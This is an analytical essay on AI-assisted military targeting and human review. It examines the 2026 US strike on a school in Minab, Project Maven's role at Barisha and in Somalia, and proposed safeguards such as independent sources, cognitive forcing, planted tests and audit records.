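Speed can protect civilians because information about a target goes out of date. In November 2023 the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers last checked his location. According to Kingsley, the strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

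These examples mostly concern delay, the time between learning something and acting on it. Review suffers mainly from volume, the number of targets each person has to judge in a shift. A military can reduce delay without increasing volume, for example by warning a pilot in two seconds or striking a launcher three minutes after a careful check. The seven-hour gap was partly a result of volume. Officers told Kingsley that because of the number of attacks, hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike.

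Supporters of AI also argue that faster analysis leaves people more time to think. The IDF says that its tools let people focus on assessment and verification. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that software can take over technical details while people concentrate on larger choices, such as complying with the law of war. But Kahn adds that this would happen "in a perfect world", and warns that having a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

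Whether faster software gives analysts more time to review each target depends on what commanders do with the time saved. A former Israeli military leader told The Washington Post that software had compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. If a week means 40 hours and the number of targets stays the same, analysts gain more than 39 hours to look for reasons not to strike. If commanders ask for 80 times as many targets, analysts gain no time. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel was introduced, and that the system generated 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate.

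Evidence from Somalia, where the United States tried out early military AI, doesn't support the hopeful view any better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm increased when it was introduced. The United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the software may not have caused the increase.

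## Errors that the machine and the reviewer share

Extra time helps reviewers only if they can use it to find information missing from the software's data. An analyst who spends an hour comparing a recommendation with the database entry behind it will find that the two agree. Something like this seems to have happened before the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Several agencies and many officers handled a target whose description was roughly a decade out of date, and none of them took it off the list.

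### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the school building had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the school from the base. Nearby watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the school's walls had been painted blue and pink. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

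The missile hit the school in the first hours of the war. The provincial governor said it hit at about 10:45 a.m. But a father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the school was hit. A media organisation with government ties sat in on the father's interview. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations fact-finding mission reported more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of the dead and matched some of the names to those on body bags and caskets.

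Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and only the United States used Tomahawks in the war, though President Trump at first blamed Iran. Officials briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-September, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report. Nearly everything public about how the school became a target therefore comes from anonymous sources, and some of their accounts conflict.

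### An old label and a lost note

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and a designated agency is supposed to keep each entry up to date. According to people briefed on the inquiry, the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

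The Post's sources were less sure how the building had been labelled. One said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A reviewer would have needed different evidence to catch each error. A recent photograph could show that a building labelled as a factory was a school, but if the label was right and the coordinates were wrong, someone had to compare the coordinates with the building they were supposed to mark.

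According to The Decoder, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, at least one analyst in the American system flagged the site's changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database. Later reviews did not update the entry. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) also mentions the analyst's concern in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and complains that the school was on lists of "verified targets".

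An analyst working for the military had assessed the site correctly in the 2019 note, which makes the failure worse than an error nobody could have seen. But a reviewer who checked the database in 2026 would have found only the old label, with no sign that anyone had questioned it. Israel's Gospel system reportedly had a similar problem in 2021, when the Israeli military discarded intelligence on sites that analysts had judged not to be targets.

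Several things made an update less likely. The DIA had not made Iran's navy a high priority, concentrating instead on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command. Staff also may not re-examine a listed target until someone considers striking it, according to a former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. If so, catching outdated information about a site that has been listed for many years depends mostly on the last review before an attack.

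The United States had made much the same mistake before it had any such software. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

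### Maven's part in the strike

The Post reports that while the military was planning the campaign's strikes, the Maven Smart System suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. This describes the campaign as a whole, and no public account establishes that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that it did, because the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades and would probably have listed the site already. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

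Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on the record only that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for civilian deaths in the campaign. The inquiry also examined whether AI or other data-processing software was at fault, but officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely.

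Albergotti (2026) goes further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even an internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for using software to look for changes, but it doesn't show that the software the military was using had no part in the mistake. Maven may have ranked the school as a target without catching the error, or it may only have displayed an outdated list in a modern interface.

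Either way, a ranking based on the DIA's entry would have added no evidence that the building was military. Reviewers could easily have thought it did, because they would have seen a database label and a software recommendation that agreed.

The final review that Albergotti describes has a similar problem. People normally look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and ask for a computer-vision comparison of the images if they notice anything odd. But he also writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current photographs with older ones. So they needed the comparison to notice the anomaly that would have led them to request it. Former military officials did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison.

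Better object recognition would not have solved the problem at Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and they measure how well each can identify objects in an image, such as telling a truck from a tank. The database had the right location for the Minab building, and the question was who had been using it since 2016.

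### Warnings about old intelligence

In July 2026 CNN published a different explanation from three sources, who said that senior commanders had received warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date and had approved the strikes anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. Common Dreams quotes CNN's description of messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

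If that is right, Minab was only partly a shared error. The analysts may have had no reason to doubt the label, but the commanders knew that some labels were unreliable. This would be an override in the wrong direction, because people kept the target despite a warning from the software that gave them reason to check it.

An alert that an entry is old is still much weaker than an alert that a building is a school. If the platform attached the same alert to hundreds of entries, the alerts wouldn't show a commander which entries were dangerous, and the commander might start treating them as routine. CNN's sources did not say how many alerts there were, so outsiders can't tell whether commanders dismissed a few specific alerts or one that appeared on half the list.

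There was probably time to recheck the targets of the opening strikes. At half an hour each, about 42 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. The United States and Israel had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets, according to the IDF, and they chose the day on which the war began. The whole list was longer, and some sites would have needed new imagery. That could have delayed the attack by a few days, but delay matters less before a planned attack than when a rocket launcher is preparing to fire.

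Hegseth's attitude to restrictions may also have mattered. He criticised "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference shortly after the war began, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). He said this after the school had been hit, so it is weak evidence about the pressures on officers before the strike.

### Where someone could have refused

The public accounts and normal American procedure suggest six points at which someone might have removed the school from the list.

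| Stage | Who could have refused | What they needed to know | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | DIA or Central Command intelligence staff | The analyst's 2019 note | The note did not reach the database |
| Setting the coordinates | Central Command officers | The age of the entry, and what newer images showed | They used outdated data, and investigators had yet to learn why nobody double-checked it |
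| Legal review | Military lawyers | That the building was a school | Lawyers would have removed a known school |
| Last check, 24 to 48 hours before | Analysts | How the site had changed since the entry was written | Nobody has said whether they asked for an image comparison |
| Approval | A senior commander, usually of three-star rank | Which targets still needed checking | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |
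| Launch | The missile crew | What was at the site that morning | No report of a live view |

The lawyers and the missile crew were in the weakest position to catch the error. A lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base can ask about civilians nearby, but has no particular reason to ask whether the base is still a base. The crew, on a ship hundreds of kilometres away, would have had coordinates. The analysts and the officers who set the coordinates had a better chance, because intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite pictures. Investigators were also looking at that agency's work.

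Knowing that the building had become a school would have been enough reason to refuse at every stage. Because all six opportunities to refuse depended on that same fact, they were worth much less than six independent checks. If one analyst had compared a current image with the old one and shared the result, everyone later in the chain would have known. Either nobody made the comparison or the result was not passed on, and each person could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked.

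The strength of that defence depends on CNN's account. The mistake is understandable if an analyst trusted a label without knowing it was old, but less so if a commander knew the intelligence needed checking and had the authority to wait.

### Two inquiries

Central Command has been slow to release what it learned. A general from outside the command led the Pentagon's investigation and submitted a first version in April, but Central Command kept it. Members of Congress were still asking for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

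Cohen's sources also said that the military had skipped a standard step. After a strike, analysts assess the damage in three phases, and the third is a thorough review of all relevant imagery and intelligence, usually by the DIA. The first two phases were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that the delay since April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

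The sources said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, while its commanders were still launching strikes. Under either explanation, if other entries in the database had the same fault, the people reviewing them could not learn from this one.

In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable", and the mission found no evidence of military use. According to AsiaOne, the mission concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it.

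American officials described an old entry for a building and did not mention the commander. Both accounts could be true, since a recent report about a person might have led planners to strike a building that was already on the list. In either case, the missing check would be finding out what kind of building it was and who else would be there. Someone had to do this even with good evidence that a commander was inside.

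The mission also went beyond carelessness, writing that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. CNN's report of ignored warnings would give this some support, but officers could know that a database was out of date without knowing that a particular target might be a school. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning on war crimes, although its author has no doubt that both the United States and Israel committed such crimes during the conflict. The mission had asked the United States for information but had no replies to work with, so it had to infer what American officers knew. Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose does not address the charge of recklessness.

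### The Chinese ship

At Minab the shared error was an old database entry, but a reviewer can also create a shared error by passing on what software has produced. This seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when an analyst's false, AI-assisted report led the US military to launch aircraft for the boarding of a Chinese ship, according to CNN.

The analyst was the first person who could have rejected the AI's output. The officers who planned the boarding then read it in an intelligence report, and because the report came from an analyst, it looked like evidence that a person had gathered or checked. If a commander had asked whether a human had reviewed it, the truthful answer would have been yes. To catch the error, the officers needed to know which statements came from the software and what source, if any, supported each one. A second analyst who only read the report for consistency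 would probably have approved it.

Somebody stopped the operation, but several people had presumably accepted the report before then, because a military doesn't send aircraft on one analyst's word. If an officer caught the error by asking for the original source and finding none, other units could copy that procedure. If new intelligence happened to arrive in time, the ship's crew and the boarding party were lucky.

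The mistake was also easier to correct because the operation was a boarding. Aircraft on the way to a boarding can turn back, and even a team that had reached the ship could have searched it and found nothing. At the school in Minab, the mistake became visible only when the missile hit, too late to protect the people inside.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres from the compound, a 35-year-old labourer called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Citing Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, Shabibi reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters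 killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. If Barakat's account is right, people made the mistake when they judged the vehicle to be a threat. Maven still contributed to the deaths, because people might not have noticed the men without the detection.

A detection of this kind gives a commander a new decision without the knowledge to make it well. The commander at Barisha had troops on the ground during a dangerous raid and an unexplained vehicle nearby. To refuse the strike, the commander would have needed some idea of where the vehicle had come from and who was in it. Most of the cameras were pointed elsewhere, so there may have been little footage to consult. The helicopter crews were closer, but it is unclear how well they could see the men.

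A military would want the same feature because it could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI detection led to an attack, but it doesn't fully establish what the people who ordered the attack knew.

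### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also tries to measure Maven's effect over many strikes. It compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the Pentagon brought Maven to Baledogle, an airbase there used by American special forces. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. In the version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that civilian deaths rose after Maven was introduced.

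The choice of Somalia makes some sense, because the United States had been fighting there for a decade before Maven arrived. But counts of civilian deaths differ widely by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared American actions since 2007 and estimates that these and other likely American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians, in 37 incidents. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths, so Airwars' estimate is 18 to 33 times the official count. A study that used the official count would have very few deaths to compare.

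The official figures may also depend on who counts as a civilian. According to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. A document from the command and remarks by a former special operations commander suggested that the command might be counting all military-age men killed in airstrikes as combatants. If so, farmers in that group whom software had wrongly picked out as targets would not have been recorded as civilian deaths. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which avoid that problem but can miss deaths in remote areas or in places controlled by Al Shabaab, the insurgent group the United States was fighting.

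Even with a perfect count, the looser strike rules of 2017 could explain a rise in civilian deaths after December. If the rules doubled the number of strikes and the average harm from each stayed the same, civilian deaths would double even if Maven played no part. The rules could also have raised the harm per strike by letting commanders accept more risk to bystanders.

Dividing deaths by the number of strikes would deal with part of this, but it could also hide an effect of the software. If Maven found targets that people would have missed, as it did at Barisha, it may be one reason there were more strikes. Adjusting for the number of strikes would remove that contribution from the analysis.

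The looser rules came several months before Maven, but there are too few cases for researchers to use those months to separate the effects of the two reliably. Airwars' 37 incidents over almost 19 years average about two a year, and at that rate one or two bad strikes could reverse the result.

Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. The battles for Mosul and Raqqa, which killed large numbers of civilians, had ended earlier in 2017, so a similar comparison there would probably show civilian harm falling after Maven arrived. Neither that fall nor the increase in Somalia would be good evidence of the software's effect on civilian harm.

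Shabibi's more modest finding, the lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend. Maven's supporters are better placed than he is to produce that evidence, but they would need to say which strikes Maven contributed to, which remains classified. Single strikes are also hard to check. After an American strike on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". An outsider could test that answer only with the targeting records, including what the reviewers saw and which of their sources had already passed through software.

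## Measures to make human review effective

A rule requiring someone to look at a current photograph of the school in Minab could have kept it off the target list. Most proposals for improving review are similar rules or software features. Researchers have tested several of them, mainly on civilians doing ordinary tasks, and nearly all of them slow review or cause valid targets to be missed.

### A second source with a date

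The rule that best fits Minab would require a reviewer to confirm each target from a source the software hasn't used, and to record when someone last observed the site. This addresses errors that the reviewer and the software share. The source has to be independent because a second database may have copied its label from the first. The reviewer also needs the observation date, since a database entry can look recent when a clerk has only saved it again.

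In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the shared data hid 40 of those errors, and the analyst caught 32 in all. If a fresh image exposed 30 of the 40 hidden errors and the analyst caught half of those too, the total would rise to about 46, so roughly 14 fewer wrong targets would get through.

Getting a second source takes drone time, satellite time and staff. A military that chooses the day of its attack can do this for most fixed sites, but a crew chasing a rocket launcher often can't. A graded rule would require more evidence when the last observation is old or the building is of a type that civilians normally use. A second source is harder to find for a man whom software has picked out by his phone contacts, and commanders may drop the requirement when they want more names. At the start of the Gaza war, Israel's army reportedly halved the human-derived intelligence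 needed to validate a Lavender prediction.

Software can do part of the image review. Albergotti describes reviewers who ask for a computer comparison of old and new images only if they notice something odd. Running the comparison on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something odd first.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarizes a Bloomberg report of 22 September 2026 that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and contradictions, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before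 a strike. Pentagon officials stressed that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts had hoped for automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for people to examine.

An AI checker adds an independent test only if it uses evidence that the original recommendation didn't. A checker that consults the same old database entry will find a naval facility and agree with the recommendation, and a reviewer may then count the same evidence three times. Checking a current image or an Iranian business directory might reveal the school, whereas using a different AI model on the same entry would help much less. A village clinic may not appear on any public map, so a missing listing is poor evidence that a building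 is military.

The new checks also don't fix the source of the error. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst may resolve a flag in Maven while a colleague using another tool still sees the old label. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab was lost in much the same way. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a newer system to replace its old target database, but The Decoder describes the transition as delayed.

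Somebody must also act on the flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have passed into civilian use, and the checker flags 8 of them along with 10% of the rest. That makes 107 flags, of which about one in 13 is a real problem. At half an hour each, five analysts could clear them in a 12-hour shift, a small effort to prevent eight possible strikes like the one in Minab. But a hurried commander who sees a hundred mostly false alerts might dismiss them, as CNN's sources said commanders did before the war with Iran. Maven could block a flagged target until a named person records how they resolved the flag. That would make the alerts much harder to ignore, but it would need an exception for emergencies.

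### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

To make sure analysts form their own opinion, the software could show an image without its label, ask for a judgment, and only then reveal the label.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping human and AI judgments separate. It compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with a procedure that combines independent human and AI judgments. The independent procedure was more accurate across 10 datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including medical diagnosis, deception and rearrest. In a further comparison, it also beat advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than chance. According to the paper, advice falls short because people don't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and rely on advice too little overall.

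A targeting staff could let a proposal go forward when the analyst and the software agree, and send disagreements to a second analyst. Merely recording the analyst's first answer would be less effective, since Holbrook's participants mostly abandoned their first answers when the robot disagreed. The record would still let a military count how often its analysts give up a correct judgment, which it can't do from an ordinary approval log.

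Hiding the label adds only seconds to the review of a vehicle in an image. It's less useful when the software scores a man on weeks of phone data, because few analysts could form their own opinion of him in the time available. Even with the label hidden, analysts will know that the software flagged the picture for some reason. Mixing in unflagged pictures would weaken that hint but add work.

### Tests of cognitive forcing

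Asking for a judgment first is an example of cognitive forcing, the use of interface features that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions but misrecognised the meal a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. The analysis covered 199 people.

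When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away rejected the ingredient it named 36% of the time. Cognitive forcing raised this catch rate to 52%. Many of those who rejected the bad advice picked another wrong ingredient, so they found the right one only 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. That matters less for a reviewer of strikes, who prevents the harm just by refusing.

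People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. It also did not improve results overall. Across all questions, participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing raised the share of people who did not choose its ingredient from roughly 28% to 33%. Forcing therefore made people more sceptical of good advice too, though by less than it improved their response to bad advice.

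Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, got a weaker result with 214 people reviewing AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than the "what if" group, and these were the lowest and highest rates of the four. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a military shouldn't choose between such prompts based on which ones its analysts prefer.

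Neither experiment took place in a military setting. In the targeting experiments by Holbrook's team and at West Point, participants answered before they received advice, but no comparison group received the advice first. An assumptions prompt for a target might read, "What shows that this building is still in military use, and from what date?" It would take a few seconds, and at Minab it would have directed the analyst to the right fact, but an analyst who had already answered two hundred such questions might answer by habit.

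### Uncertainty, data age and alternatives

The meal experiment also tested a version of the interface that warned users by displaying the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. This made no significant difference to overall performance compared with the explanation alone. At Minab, even an accurate confidence score for the building's identity would not have shown who was using the building.

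The age of the evidence would be more useful there, especially next to the label, as in "naval facility, last observed 2013". It is easy to display if the database records it, but many old entries may lack a reliable date. Old dates will also stop standing out if half the targets on the list have them. Staff could sort targets by the age of the evidence and start with the oldest.

Talbert complains that a commander can't choose a safer target if the software leaves it off the screen. To address this, the screen could also list the next two targets, with the expected harm to civilians from each, and the options to "wait" or "look again". Comparing more options takes longer, which matters when aircraft are short of fuel. The software still determines which three targets appear, so someone should occasionally check the one it ranked fourth.

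### Explanations

Explanations may make people less averse to software, as more detailed information did in Shereshevsky's research, but bad recommendations can also come with plausible reasons. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations raised people's confidence in a system without reducing overreliance, because people took the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The people in the meal experiment who had an 8% success rate were given an explanation, but every version with AI advice included one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

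An explanation is more useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. An analyst who reads "Label from a 2013 image; no later image consulted" knows where to look. A fluent paragraph on the building's importance to the Iranian navy gives the analyst nothing to check, and a language model can write one just as easily when the building is a school and not a barracks.

### Training on known failures

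Patricia Brennan argues in a paper for The Washington Institute that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. A general warning is unlikely to teach them this, and such a warning did little to help Skitka's students.

Practice on real failures has a better chance of working, because analysts learn what a mistake looks like and which source exposes it. A course on Maven could include the outdated label at Minab, a vehicle whose occupants nobody had identified, and an intelligence report with no original source. The course would need regular revision, since a software update can remove one weakness and introduce another. Similar errors still occurred after the Army retrained Patriot crews, which is a reason to expect only modest gains.

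### Planted errors and airport baggage

Trainers can't know whether a course has worked unless they measure what analysts do in ordinary shifts. Airports have been able to do this with baggage screeners for more than twenty years by using threat image projection, which inserts a digital picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine shows that the picture was a test if the screener marks it, and reports a miss if the screener passes the bag. Supervisors can calculate a catch rate from these tests and a false alarm rate from the harmless bags that screeners stop.

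The tests also make threats less rare, which should help screeners stay alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Suppose 25 analysts each review 100 targeting recommendations per shift, and two in every hundred are planted errors. After two shifts, the unit will have faced 100 planted errors, enough to estimate the share it catches to within about 10 percentage points. One analyst would need 50 shifts to face that many, so the method is better for judging a procedure than for ranking individuals.

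The method is harder to use for targets than for baggage because staff can't check an analyst's refusal as directly as a screener's supervisor can check a suspicious bag by opening it. To estimate how often analysts wrongly refuse targets, staff would have to plant some well-confirmed targets as well, or re-examine a sample of refusals with better intelligence.

A planted target could also get someone killed if it reached a weapon. The software would therefore have to give each one coordinates that no weapon could accept, and remove it as soon as the analyst had decided. The lawyer and the commander would never see these tests, so a military would have to examine their reviews in exercises instead.

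When reviewers are tested with planted errors, the choice of errors matters most. If every planted error is a mislabeled farm truck, a good score doesn't show that reviewers would catch a mistake caused by an outdated database. A better test would take a real site known to have changed use, restore its old entry, and leave the recent image where a diligent analyst could find it. Airport screening is a warning against relying on narrow tests. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had worked with projected images for years. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, while the projected images tested only the person at the X-ray screen.

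### A reviewer who argues against the strike

A second reviewer whose only job is to find reasons against a strike can't so easily assume that someone earlier in the chain has checked the target.

If two analysts each catch half of the wrong recommendations and refuse 5% of the correct ones, and either can stop a strike, together they catch 75% and refuse nearly 10%. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, adding the second analyst prevents 25 more wrongful strikes and blocks about 43 more valid ones. This assumes they make their mistakes independently. At Minab, a second reader of the same entry would probably have added nothing, so the second analyst needs separate access to imagery and other sources.

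Assigned opposition can also become a formality. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people told to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking in a group than people who really disagreed. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, but the office did not prevent the surprise of October 2023. The office dealt with warnings of attack, not targets, but its failure suggests that an objector needs the power to delay a decision as well as permission to criticise it.

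### Minimum review times

A minimum review time per target would rule out the 20-second check. At 30 minutes each, one analyst could approve no more than 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, and a commander who wanted more would need more analysts.

The delay rule works best together with the requirement for a second source, because analysts need something to check while they wait. In the meal experiment, a 30-second delay gave people time to form their own opinion from a photograph. An analyst with only one old label would have nothing else to examine.

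It also can't apply to incoming missiles or mobile launchers. Any exemption for urgent targets would require a separate count of the targets exempted, because a commander who is short of targets can call most of them urgent.

### Protecting people who refuse

Petrov expected that nobody would blame him for passing the false alarm on to his superiors. An analyst is in the same position when approving a target is routine and refusing one means explaining the decision to an impatient superior. Military law protects soldiers who refuse a clearly unlawful order, but an analyst who only suspects that a target's label is out of date can't show that the strike would be unlawful.

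A commander could let any reviewer put a target on hold without proposing a replacement, and drop targets-per-day from performance reviews. Anyone who overruled the hold would have to sign a written reason. Israel's signals intelligence unit once had an informal version of this protection that let junior analysts appeal to their bosses' superiors. Civil aviation has a formal system for admitting mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to a program run by NASA, usually without a penalty if the error was unintentional. The program has received a great many reports, but that doesn't show that protected analysts would catch more wrong targets.

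Some people would use the protection to avoid hard decisions, and some valid targets would escape while staff resolved a hold. The planted tests could help by revealing analysts who refuse far more correct targets than others do.

### Three of ten posts

Someone has to write these rules, run the tests and revise both when the software changes. In the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a finding by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the Pentagon had filled three of the 10 authorised posts for that work as of February 2026.

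GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon. It also describes a January 2026 strategy that prioritized speed and directed the Pentagon to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, and four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs. According to GAO, an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for fully defining and identifying the AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

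The vacancies bear on whether anyone outside a command would notice analysts approving bad strikes. They aren't evidence that analysts do so, because the three employees don't review targets and Central Command has its own staff. GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three cases were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. The 10 selected projects can't represent all 378, and not all 10 concerned targeting. But a military that doesn't monitor a system's output can't know the system's error rate, so it can't tell how much its reviewers need to catch.

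### Records for an outside audit

An official who says that a human approved every strike could be describing any of the procedures above, or none. An inspector would need records to tell which procedure was used, if any, and the software could collect most of them automatically.

| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation displayed, with its score, the threshold and the software version | Whether commanders accepted weaker matches when targets ran short |
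| The origin and date of each source, and which ones the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer had independent evidence |
| The first judgment, final decision, reason and time taken | How often people deferred, and how quickly |
| Flags, holds and refusals, with the name of anyone who overruled them | Whether reviewers could really refuse |
| Results of planted tests, including well-confirmed targets | The catch rate and the false rejection rate |
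| Later findings about targets that were struck or refused | Whether the test results matched events |

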